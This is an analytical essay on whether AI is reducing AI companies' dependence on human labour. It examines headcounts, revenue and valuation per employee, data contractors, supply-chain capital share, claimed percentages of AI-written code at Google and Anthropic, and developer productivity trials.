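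Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly the quantity people want responds to price. If AI cuts the labour per unit by a factor of *k*, the cost falls by the same factor, and *ε* stays constant, then the amount of labour changes by a factor of

$$k^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

With *k* at 2, employment rises by about 41% if *ε* is 1.5 and falls by about 29% if *ε* is 0.5. Employment grows only when *ε* is above 1. The formula includes only labour costs, so it overstates the effect for work that also needs expensive computing.

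OpenAI also needs staff to serve new customers. In February 2026 it had more than 9 million paying business users. If it needed one specialist for every 10,000 of them (an invented ratio), it would employ 900. If AI then let each specialist serve twice as many users while the number of users tripled, OpenAI would need 1,350. Growth on this scale is plausible, since OpenAI told Fortune that run-rate revenue from its business customers doubled in the third quarter. But the extra jobs would be in sales and customer support, so they would not be evidence of how far AI had automated research.

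Competition can keep research staff numbers high even when AI makes each researcher far more productive. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 researchers, and AI doubles what every researcher produces. If one company halved its research staff, it would produce as much as before, but only half as much as its rival. Both have a reason to keep everyone, and to hire more if they can. Cutting staff becomes attractive when additional researchers no longer produce enough to justify their pay, for instance because there is too little computing power for their experiments.

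### OpenAI's revenue per employee

OpenAI's annualized revenue per employee, based on reported headcount, rose from about $2.1 million in late 2023 to about $5.1 million in early 2026. The 2023 estimate uses annualized revenue of $1.6 billion, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported that figure in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, shortly after OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. The 2026 estimate multiplies Sacra's first-quarter revenue figure of $5.7 billion by four.

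Anthropic's annualized revenue per employee was similar to OpenAI's in early 2026. Its accounts imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.75 billion, and if it hired at a steady pace, it had about 3,500 employees by the end of March. That works out to about $5.5 million per employee. The same method gives $12.8 million for the third quarter.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If the company had stayed at 4,500 people, its annualized revenue per employee was $8.9 million. If it was hiring evenly towards 8,000, it had about 6,900 people by the end of September, and the figure was $5.8 million. Revenue per employee may therefore have risen by three-quarters since March, or by only about 15%. Price and demand affect either figure, as they do Anthropic's.

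### What falling reliance would look like in hiring data

The number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues propose counting separately, can move in the opposite direction from total headcount. For example, a company might go from 1,000 researchers and 500 other staff to 800 researchers and 2,700 other staff in two years, more than doubling its workforce. If its research output also rose, it would now use less human research labour for each result.

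If research output rose while the number of research staff stayed flat or fell, that would be better evidence of lower labour intensity than any change in total headcount. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, so some increase in output per researcher is likely. That increase is hard to measure because the number of models released or papers published is a poor guide to their importance. Computing power also matters, since a company that triples it can run many more experiments with the same staff and no additional automation.

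A company's research staff numbers may stay flat because AI does the work or because the company cannot find suitable people. Unfilled listings and rising pay offers would suggest a shortage, meaning the company still relies heavily on its current researchers. If listings disappeared and pay offers fell while output kept growing, automation would be the more likely explanation.

Even then, the remaining 800 researchers might be indispensable. What happens after people leave is better evidence of how replaceable they were. If a research team lost a fifth of its members, the company chose not to replace them, and the team's work continued at the same pace for a year, that would be fairly strong evidence that the company could do without that fifth. The company might still need the rest, particularly if they had taken over the most difficult work. An outsider would need figures for hiring and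 departures by team to check this, and OpenAI's total headcount does not provide them.

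## Very small firms, valuation per employee and uncounted contractors

Anthropic and OpenAI employ thousands of people, but some AI firms are known for having very few employees. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, may have reached $200 million in yearly revenue with fewer than 50 staff. Safe Superintelligence, a research company without a product, is valued at about $32 billion, and only 33 people on LinkedIn list it as their employer. If AI already lets a handful of people do the work of a large company, the effect should be easiest to see at these firms.

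### How small the teams are

Midjourney's revenue per employee is hard to state because estimates vary so much. Sacra puts its 2023 recurring revenue at $200 million and its staff at 40 to 45, or $4.4 million to $5 million per employee. Latka, a database of software companies, lists 12 people in December 2022 and 107 to 111 a year later, which would make 2023 revenue per employee less than $2 million. For January 2026, AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives revenue of $500 million and 131 employees, or $3.8 million each.

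Latka's latest entry is a Forbes estimate of 60 employees in April 2026, which Latka presents as a fall from 107. But the 107 came from LinkedIn, so the fall may reflect a change of source rather than departures. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can get some information on researcher headcount from LinkedIn. This works better for large companies, because ten mistaken profiles would hardly affect a count of 5,000 but would make up almost a third of Safe Superintelligence's 33.

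Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has grown faster than Midjourney in both staff and revenue. It said in November 2025 that its team had passed 300, and Amplifying gives about 700 for June 2026, the month in which SpaceX agreed to buy the company. The table combines these counts with the revenue and prices in Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?*

| Anysphere | November 2025 | June 2026 |
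|---|---|---|
| Employees | Over 300 | About 700 |
| Run-rate revenue | $1 billion | About $4 billion |
| Price of the whole company | $29.3 billion | $60 billion |
| Revenue per employee | Up to $3.3 million | $5.7 million |
| Price per employee | Up to $98 million | $86 million |

In the spring, The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* gave a higher figure of nearly $10 million in revenue per employee, based on run-rate revenue of $2 billion and a team of 150 to 200. Cursor had already passed 300 people by then, so the true figure was probably below $7 million.

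Safe Superintelligence has stayed much smaller. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, and it had about ten employees that September, when investors valued it at $5 billion. LinkedIn lists 33 people at the company, which has no revenue, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). In July 2026 the chip designer Nvidia took a stake that will let Safe Superintelligence increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

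Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, started in February 2025 with about 30 people. Five months later it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. That valuation is $400 million per person if the team had not grown, and $200 million if it had doubled. Humans& raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.48 billion, when it was a few months old and had about 20 employees.

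Midjourney, Anysphere and Safe Superintelligence have each grown to several times their original headcount, so their early ratios describe young companies that were still hiring. Anysphere is the clearest case because it sells a tool that writes code, yet more than doubled its staff in seven months.

### What valuation per employee measures

Investors who buy part of a company are paying for the profits they expect it to make. In simplified form, the value of the whole company is

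$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{E[\pi_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where *E[π<sub>t</sub>]* is the profit they expect in year *t*, and *r* is the yearly return they require for waiting and taking risks. The number of people the company employs today does not appear in the formula. Staff costs matter only through their effect on future profits, and for a fast-growing company most of those profits are years away. Dividing *V* by current headcount therefore compares an imagined future company with the present one's staff.

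Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 comes to $193 million per employee, assuming a staff of about 5,000. The valuation includes the $65 billion that investors had just put in (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). That means $13 million of the $193 million was newly invested money. The staff count is also uncertain. Steady hiring would imply 4,100 employees at the start of June, which would raise the figure to $235 million.

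In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, or about $51 million for each of its perhaps 1,200 employees. Over the next 14 months, the valuation per employee nearly quadrupled and the number of employees roughly quadrupled. Investors had come to expect far larger profits, and Anthropic was hiring quickly to earn them.

For a company with revenue *R* and *N* employees, the ratio splits into two parts:

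$$\frac{V}{N}=\frac{V}{R}\times\frac{R}{N}$$

Anthropic's valuation was about 20.5 times its run-rate revenue of $47 billion, and that revenue was $9.4 million per employee. Multiplying 20.5 by $9.4 million gives the valuation of $193 million per employee. Only revenue per employee has any connection with how much work the staff do, and it is also affected by prices, demand and computing. The ratio of valuation to revenue depends on what investors believe about growth and future costs, and it can change overnight.

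The ratio of price to revenue can also change while the price stays the same. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, which PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) calculated as 30 times its run-rate revenue of $2 billion. By June that revenue had doubled, so the same price was only 15 times revenue. Anysphere's price per employee had also fallen since November, even though its revenue per employee had risen by at least 70%, so the two per-employee ratios would give opposite results as measures of automation.

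Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so its valuation cannot be split in this way. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, gives about $32 billion, which is $970 million for each of the 33 people on LinkedIn. Suppose investors think the company has a 10% chance of being worth $500 billion in five years and will otherwise be worth nothing. If they require a return of 10% a year, they should pay about

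$$\frac{0.1\times 500}{1.1^5}\approx \$31\ \text{billion}$$

Investors might expect a company to have 50 employees or 5,000 if it succeeds. If they expected the same profits either way, today's price and the valuation per current employee would also be the same.

A high valuation per employee can be a sign of extreme dependence on staff. 智东西 cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributed Safe Superintelligence's valuation to its outstanding reputation. That reputation is largely Sutskever's, built on work such as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current period of AI research. The company has no customers or product, so it would lose much of its value if its researchers left. It would keep its money, its access to computers and its written results. Those results may be worth something, since Nvidia invested after an unusually close look at the company's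 confidential research, but others might struggle to use them without the people who produced them.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company might be about to present its first product. If customers want it, SSI will need people to sell it and keep it running, or will have to buy those services from others. Its staffing a year or two after that would be much better evidence about automation than its staffing now.

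### Instagram and WhatsApp

Instagram and WhatsApp both reached high valuations per employee without generative AI. Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees and no revenue, for about $1 billion in April 2012. In February 2014 it agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service with 55 employees and about 450 million monthly users.

| Company | Date | Price or valuation | Employees | Per employee |
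|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | April 2012 | $1 billion | 13 | $77 million |
| WhatsApp | February 2014 | $19 billion | 55 | $345 million |
| Humans& | January 2026 | $4.48 billion | About 20 | $224 million |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $965 billion | About 5,000 | $193 million |
| Anysphere | June 2026 | $60 billion | About 700 | $86 million |
| Safe Superintelligence | July 2026 | About $32 billion | 33 (LinkedIn) | $970 million |

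WhatsApp's price per employee was well above Anthropic's and four times Anysphere's, before adjusting for inflation. Midjourney has funded itself from sales, according to AI Magazine, so no investor has valued it and it is missing from the table.

WhatsApp could stay small because an extra user cost it very little. Its customers wrote the messages, telephone companies carried them, and the app found a user's friends through the phone's address book. Midjourney had a similar advantage in its early years because it ran its service through the chat platform Discord, so it did not have to build its own app or a place for customers to help one another.

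High valuations per employee are therefore not evidence of automation by AI, since they were possible without it. The comparison with WhatsApp and Instagram does less to weaken claims based on revenue. WhatsApp's revenue in 2013 was $10.2 million, or about $185,000 per employee, and Instagram had none. Facebook bought both companies for their users and what those users might later be worth to it. Anysphere's revenue per employee is about 30 times what WhatsApp's was.

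Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, is a fairer comparison for Anysphere. When its yearly revenue reached $4 billion in early 2014, it had about 13,000 employees, or around $310,000 in revenue per employee, against $5.7 million at Anysphere. Some of that gap reflects what Anysphere pays for the AI models and computing behind its product. If those costs took 70% of its revenue (an invented figure), it would keep $1.7 million per employee, still more than five times Salesforce's revenue per employee.

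AI may explain part of what remains, since Anysphere's programmers presumably use their own product heavily. The way Anysphere sells Cursor explains another part. Over a million individual developers pay for Cursor, according to The AI Corner, and a developer who signs up with a credit card does not need a salesperson. Salesforce employed many people to sell large contracts to companies. Anysphere has hired more staff as it has won more business from large companies. Separating the two explanations would require comparing firms that sell similar products in similar ways but use AI to different degrees.

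### Workers who are not on the payroll

Small AI firms also depend on people employed by other companies. Cursor first became popular by giving developers access to models from larger companies, including Anthropic. It has since built its own model, Composer, on top of openly available models from the Chinese company Moonshot, though Cursor claims that more than 85% of Composer 2.5 is its own work, according to Amplifying. Dividing Cursor's revenue by its own headcount leaves out the researchers at other companies who made the underlying models.

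The distortion is greatest at companies that supply human-made training data. These companies pay people to write example answers, compare a model's replies, or set problems and mark the solutions. AI developers use the results to train and test models. The suppliers usually hire these people as contractors, so neither the supplier nor the AI company that buys the data counts them as employees.

Surge AI is one of the largest of these suppliers. It had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and only about 100 employees, which makes over $10 million each, more than Nvidia's $7.2 million. But a very large pool of contractors did most of the work that it sold. Suppose half of the $1 billion went to contractors at $20 an hour. That would buy 25 million hours, which is a year's work for 12,500 people working 2,000 hours each. Counting them alongside the 100 employees gives

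$$\frac{\$1\ \text{billion}}{100+12{,}500}\approx \$79{,}000$$

per full-time worker. At $40 an hour the same money would buy the work of 6,250 people, and the figure would be about $157,000. Both the pay rates and the half share are assumptions, but any plausible values would bring revenue per worker down from millions of dollars to the level of an ordinary service business.

Counting contractors as full-time equivalents matters because many of them work only a few hours a week. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That is about 17,600 hours a day, which over a year is the work of about 3,200 full-time people, so a simple headcount would have overstated the labour nearly tenfold.

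The same adjustment applies to valuation per employee. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion that month. If it had 300 people on its payroll (a number chosen for illustration), its valuation was $33 million per employee. Including the equivalent of 3,200 full-time contractors lowers that to $2.9 million per person, less than a tenth as much. Neither figure measures how much labour Mercor needs, for the same reasons that apply to Anthropic.

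Frontier AI companies buy this work as a service, so the people who do it are not included in their headcounts. There seems to be no public total for the companies' 2026 spending on it. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on data-related costs that year and about $8 billion a year by 2030. These costs include payments to human experts and for simulated environments in which models practise tasks. The figures are forecasts and include some spending on software, but they suggest that OpenAI did not expect its need for human-made data to disappear soon.

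AI produces more of the data than before, and Chan and colleagues describe this synthetic data as increasingly important in AI R&D. A company can use it in place of simple human labelling and still spend more on human data overall, as it moves to harder subjects where only a specialist would notice its models' mistakes. Ten hours from a surgeon at $150 an hour cost more than 70 hours of basic labelling at $20. Spending on human data could rise while the number of hours fell, so an outsider would need both figures to tell whether AI was replacing this labour.

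Contractors can also distort the capital share of R&D spending if the calculation leaves out payments to them. Chan and colleagues' formula counts payments to data suppliers among the "other" costs. Under this formula, a company that spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on research staff has a capital share of 60%. If it dismisses employees who prepare data and pays a supplier $1 billion for the same work, the share stays at 60%. If the calculation compared only computing with the company's own wage bill, the share would rise to 67%, although people would still be doing all the work. The rough company-wide comparison for Anthropic has this weakness because it includes only computing and personnel.

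Moving work to contractors can reduce staff leverage without any automation, because the company needs as much human work as before but fewer of the people doing it can challenge its decisions. An employee who prepares training data can see some of the company's plans, ask colleagues what the data is for and object alongside them. A contractor working from home may not know which AI company will use the data, let alone what the model will do. The firm that supplies the contractors can also usually replace one with another.

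### Labour further down the supply chain

Even a count that included every data contractor would leave out the people who design chips, build data centres and maintain power stations. Philip Trammell's network-adjusted capital share is meant to include them. It traces payments back through the supply chain and divides a product's final price between the workers and the owners of capital who received it.

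For a product *i*, the share can be written as

$$K_i=k_i+\sum_j a_{ij}K_j$$

Here *k<sub>i</sub>* is the part of the price that goes directly to the owners of the company selling the product, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the part the company spends on each input *j*. *K<sub>j</sub>* is the network-adjusted capital share of that input, which depends on the inputs used to make it. The part of the price that doesn't go to owners of capital at any stage of production goes to workers, so the network-adjusted labour share is 1 minus *K<sub>i</sub>*.

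Suppose an AI company sells a service for $100. It pays $10 to its staff, $60 for computing and $10 for human-made data, and its owners keep $20. Half the cost of the computing goes to workers somewhere in the supply chain, as does 90% of the cost of the data. The capital share is then

$$K=0.20+0.60\times0.5+0.10\times0.1=0.51$$

Workers receive the other $49, but only $10 of it appears in the company's own wage bill. If the company moved half its staff to a contractor that passed on all the money as wages, revenue per employee would double but *K* would stay at 0.51. This stability is the measure's main advantage over payroll figures, which depend on which workers the company employs directly.

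The 50% for computing in this example is close to a real figure. Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the network-adjusted capital share of US computer and electronic products is around 50% and very stable. Patel said about 60% of income in the whole economy goes to wages. So workers receive almost as large a share of the price of a computer as of the average product, even though machines do so much of the final manufacturing. Trammell's explanation is that people add a lot of value earlier in the supply chain, including by making the machines that automate the last step. He argues that, in this sense, nothing has yet been completely automated.

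Trammell expects that to change, and expects some products to eventually reach a share of 100%. For those products, people would do none of the work anywhere in the supply chain, and customers would not care that no human was involved. An AI company could do without its own researchers while still far from that point. In the $100 example, replacing every employee with AI at no extra cost would raise *K* only from 0.51 to 0.61, if the owners kept the savings.

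A capital share below 100% is also a poor guide to whether workers can be replaced, because it measures how payments are divided, not what a process could do without people. If one engineer's work accounts for 1% of the cost but nothing can be made without it, the capital share is 99%, yet output would stop if the engineer left. If the engineer negotiated a large pay rise, the capital share would fall even though the process was no less automated.

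The share also doesn't account for timing, because a dollar of wages counts the same whether it went to a chip engineer or an AI company's researcher. Servers keep working for years after the people who built them move to other jobs, but Cotra expects AI research to stop within weeks if agents had to continue it alone.

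## Developers' claims about how much of their code AI writes

Payrolls and supplier payments don't show which tasks AI has taken over. As evidence of that, AI companies most often cite their code share, the percentage of new code attributed to AI. Google put its share at over a quarter in October 2024. Anthropic reported in its share-sale filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. AI's share has clearly risen a great deal, but companies count it differently, and some have changed their method between announcements.

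### The claims in date order

Google has published the longest series of figures. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* gives those for October 2024 and autumn 2025, Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) adds one from April 2025, and Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) gives the latest. Sources for Anthropic include remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei; a claim in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026); and a measured share in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how it uses Claude in its own work. The filing's figure appears in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI gave their companies' figures at public events.

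| Date | Company | Share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| April 2025 | Google | About 30% | New code that involved engineers accepting AI suggestions |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20% to 30% | Code in the company's repositories, for some projects |
| About September 2025 | Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic, with no rule given |
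| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | "Almost all" | New code written by people who use its Codex agent |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | 90% on "many teams" | Code written at Anthropic, with no rule given |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Software behind new versions of Claude |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
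| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged into the codebase and attributed to Claude |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | That month's contributions to the codebase |

Google's numbers are the easiest to compare with one another, though their wording has changed. A person could have typed most of a change that "involves" accepted suggestions. The April 2026 announcement gives no rule for deciding when code counts as AI-generated. The 75% figure was still current in October 2026. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that month that the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

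Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave his figure of 20% to 30% for the code inside the company's repositories, which would include code written long before generative AI. If a repository holds 10 million lines that people wrote and gains a million more in a year, half of them from AI, then AI wrote 50% of the new code but under 5% of the repository. For a company with decades of old code, 20% to 30% of all its code is implausible for April 2025, so Nadella probably meant new code.

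At the same event, Mark Zuckerberg had no current figure for Meta but guessed that AI would do about half of its development within a year. Meta later set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes this as aiming for levels similar to Google's. But if all engineers wrote equal amounts of code and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could reach its target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code.

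OpenAI seems not to have published a figure for the share of its code that AI writes. Sam Altman's remark in October 2025 was about the people who write the code, so it would have counted an engineer who typed every line by hand but had used Codex for something else. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that Codex accounted for 99.8% of weekly output tokens generated within the company. This is the share of AI output that came from Codex rather than the chatbot ChatGPT. It leaves out code that people typed, and some of the Codex output isn't code, since OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters use Codex too. As a measure of adoption, the 99.8% reflects the heaviest users; for the average OpenAI worker, Codex's share was a little over 85%.

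Anthropic's reported share of AI-written code appears to fall between January and May 2026 and then recover, probably because the company changed what it was counting. Anthropic says in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of over 80% covers only lines merged into production that its tools can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure of over 80% conservative because the tools miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes automatically generated code that nobody typed.

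Some press coverage has also changed what the filing's figure refers to. The filing gives a share of one month's contributions to the company's codebase, a term that could include apps and internal tools as well as the software that trains models. The title of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes the figure as a share of Claude's own code.

### One week's work under different rules

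The oldest rule counts accepted characters. A code editor suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The editor records both, and the share is

$$\frac{\text{accepted characters}}{\text{accepted characters}+\text{typed characters}}$$

*AI in Software Engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) left pasted text out of the total and reported an AI share of 50% in June 2024. Four months later, Pichai put the AI share of all new code at just over a quarter. A drop in AI use is unlikely to explain the difference. Pichai's total was probably larger, since new code also includes pasted text and edits that older software makes automatically.

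A second rule counts only merged lines, meaning those that an engineer or an agent submitted and the company added to its main codebase after review. This leaves out abandoned drafts and throwaway experiments. A program then attributes each added line to AI or to a person, but it can make mistakes either way. It may credit a person with a line that an engineer copied from a chatbot, or still credit the agent with a line that an engineer rewrote.

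Companies can also count whole changes, which programmers usually call pull requests. Each pull request is a set of edits submitted together for review. Under this method, each pull request has one author, and a one-line correction counts as much as a new 2,000-line feature.

A hypothetical engineer merges five changes in a week. One is a 300-line feature, half of it typed and half accepted from the editor's suggestions. Another is 700 lines of tests that an agent wrote alone. The other three are bug fixes of ten lines each, typed by hand. An agent also writes 1,000 lines of experimental scripts, which the engineer runs once and deletes. Every line is 40 characters long, and the editor doesn't record what the agent does.

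| Rule | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole changes written by an agent | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Whole changes involving AI | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Accepted characters | 6,000 of 13,200 | 45% |
| Merged lines | 850 of 1,030 | 83% |
| All lines, including scripts | 1,850 of 2,030 | 91% |
| Lines by people who use AI | 2,030 of 2,030 | 100% |

Scripts that never reached the product account for the entire gap between 83% and 91%, which is about as large as the gap between Anthropic's May figure and its leaders' estimates.

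None of the six percentages measures time. If finding the three bugs took four of the week's five days, AI saved little time even though it wrote most of the code. Counting lines also gives more credit for longer code, even when that code does no more. Suppose a person and an agent each build one equally useful feature, the person in 100 lines and the agent in 400. The agent's share is 80%, although it did half the work.

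### Amodei's forecast of March 2025

On 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The six-month deadline fell on 10 September 2025. Amodei didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic or say how to measure AI's share of code.

The forecast was wrong if it was about programming in general. Google's share that autumn was 50%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. These estimates are guesses, and they include code that AI only helped with, so the share that AI wrote was probably lower.

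In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff repeated this as 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Measured by merged lines, the forecast was very probably false even at Anthropic. AI's share of merged lines was in the low single digits before February 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. If it had already reached 90% by September 2025, the company would have had no reason to publish the lower figure for May.

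The second part of the forecast, that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026, was still wrong by the same measure two months after its deadline. By September 2026 Anthropic reported a share of over 90% for its own codebase, about a year later than forecast. Google's last published share is 75%, and nobody has measured the share for the software industry as a whole. The forecast was much too early, but it was more accurate than many engineers expected in early 2025, when they doubted that AI could write production code on this scale at all.

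### Combining the share with the volume

Anthropic's filing has a second figure about code. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, as 金融界 reports. Together the two figures give an estimate of how much code people still write themselves. With *V* for code per engineer relative to 2024 and *s* for AI's share, human-written code per engineer, again relative to 2024, is

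$$H = V(1-s)$$

If *V* is 45 and *s* is 90%, *H* is 4.5. Each engineer would be writing four and a half times as much code by hand as in 2024, on top of directing agents that wrote nine times as much again. Human-written code falls below its 2024 level only if

$$s > 1-\frac{1}{V} = 1-\frac{1}{45}\approx 97.8\%$$

"Over 90%" could mean a share on either side of that line. At 95%, *H* would be 2.25, and at 99% it would be 0.45. The published figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's engineers write less code than they used to, though the engineers probably do. One employee quoted in the company's essay had written no code for about five months.

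The calculation assumes that people wrote nearly all of the code in 2024, which is safe because Claude's share was still in the low single digits at the start of 2025. If its share was 3% throughout 2024, the threshold changes by less than 0.1 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that September's share applies to the whole quarter. If volume was still rising, September's volume was above the quarterly average, and the threshold for that month was higher than 97.8%.

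A more doubtful assumption is that both figures use the same unit. "Contributions" could mean whole changes, while the volume of code is presumably in lines. If Claude wrote 90% of changes and its changes were five times as long as those people wrote, it would have written

$$\frac{0.9\times 5}{0.9\times 5+0.1\times 1}\approx 97.8\%$$

of the lines, and human-written code per engineer would be almost exactly where it was in 2024.

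The formula also counts every line not credited to Claude as human work, which Anthropic says is wrong for its merged-line figure. Suppose the September count has the same gaps and leaves 10% of lines unattributed. People would be writing less than in 2024 if more than 78% of those unattributed lines were automatically generated or were written by Claude but missed by the tools. That share is high, but not impossible given how much total volume has grown.

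These figures are per engineer, and Anthropic has many more engineers than in 2024. Its whole workforce has grown 5.6-fold since the end of that year. If the number of engineers grew at the same rate, they would write less code in total than in 2024 only if AI wrote more than 99.6% of the company's code.

The volume figure of 45 is puzzling because Anthropic gave a multiple of 8 for the second quarter of 2026, also relative to 2024. (The same essay elsewhere makes the baseline 2021 to 2025.) A rise from 8 to 45 would mean that code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. Agents working in parallel could have caused this, or the two figures may measure different things. The 8 describes the "typical" engineer, which may mean the median, while the 45 may be a mean raised by a few engineers with very high output. For example, if nine engineers merged 8 times as much code as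 before and a tenth engineer, running hundreds of agents, merged 378 times as much, the median would be 8 and the mean 45.

The same arithmetic for the second quarter gives a threshold of 87.5%, and "over 80%" could fall on either side of it. At exactly 80%, *H* is 1.6. Taking both pairs of figures at their lower limits would imply that handwritten code per engineer nearly tripled between spring and late summer, while staff were handing more and more of their coding to Claude. Rounded lower limits are too imprecise for this calculation when the AI share is close to 100%, because the human part is the small difference between two large numbers.

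### Whether AI-written code saves labour

If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time (a hypothetical figure), Amdahl's law implies that the engineer can do at most about 1.4 times as much work, even if AI writes all the code. The rest of the engineer's time goes to deciding what to build, finding out why something broke and reading other people's changes.

An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Human review has become the bottleneck that Anthropic predicted, and the company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. So people have presumably stopped reading much of the code closely, and an engineer's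 approval, which Google mentions alongside its 75% figure, may now involve much less work than in 2024.

Anthropic's most detailed study of its own staff is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), by Huang, Seethor and colleagues. They surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 staff at length and analysed records of how staff used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Merged code changes per engineer per day rose by 67% over the period when staff took up Claude Code.

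Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have been done. This matters for labour intensity because such work adds to output without freeing anyone from an existing task. As a rough illustration, suppose an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150 and Claude was involved in 60% of it, or 90 units. About 24 of those units, roughly half of the gain, would be work that would otherwise not have been done. Without them, output would have risen only to 126.

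AI can do valuable work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so Anthropic did not save four years of wages.

By March 2026 the estimates were far higher. In a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids most of the problem of counting extra work. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

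The best-known evidence for that comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks from those projects, each taking about two hours. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When it was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

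The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time checking and tidying the ones they kept. That code would still count as AI-written in a measure of AI's share of code.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since the models were far weaker than today's and the participants knew their projects unusually well. The gap between the programmers' beliefs and the measurements is more relevant today. They believed they took 20% less time with AI, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% more, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic researchers were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular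 reason to expect the error to have stayed the same size, but the gain would be large even after this correction.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
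|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

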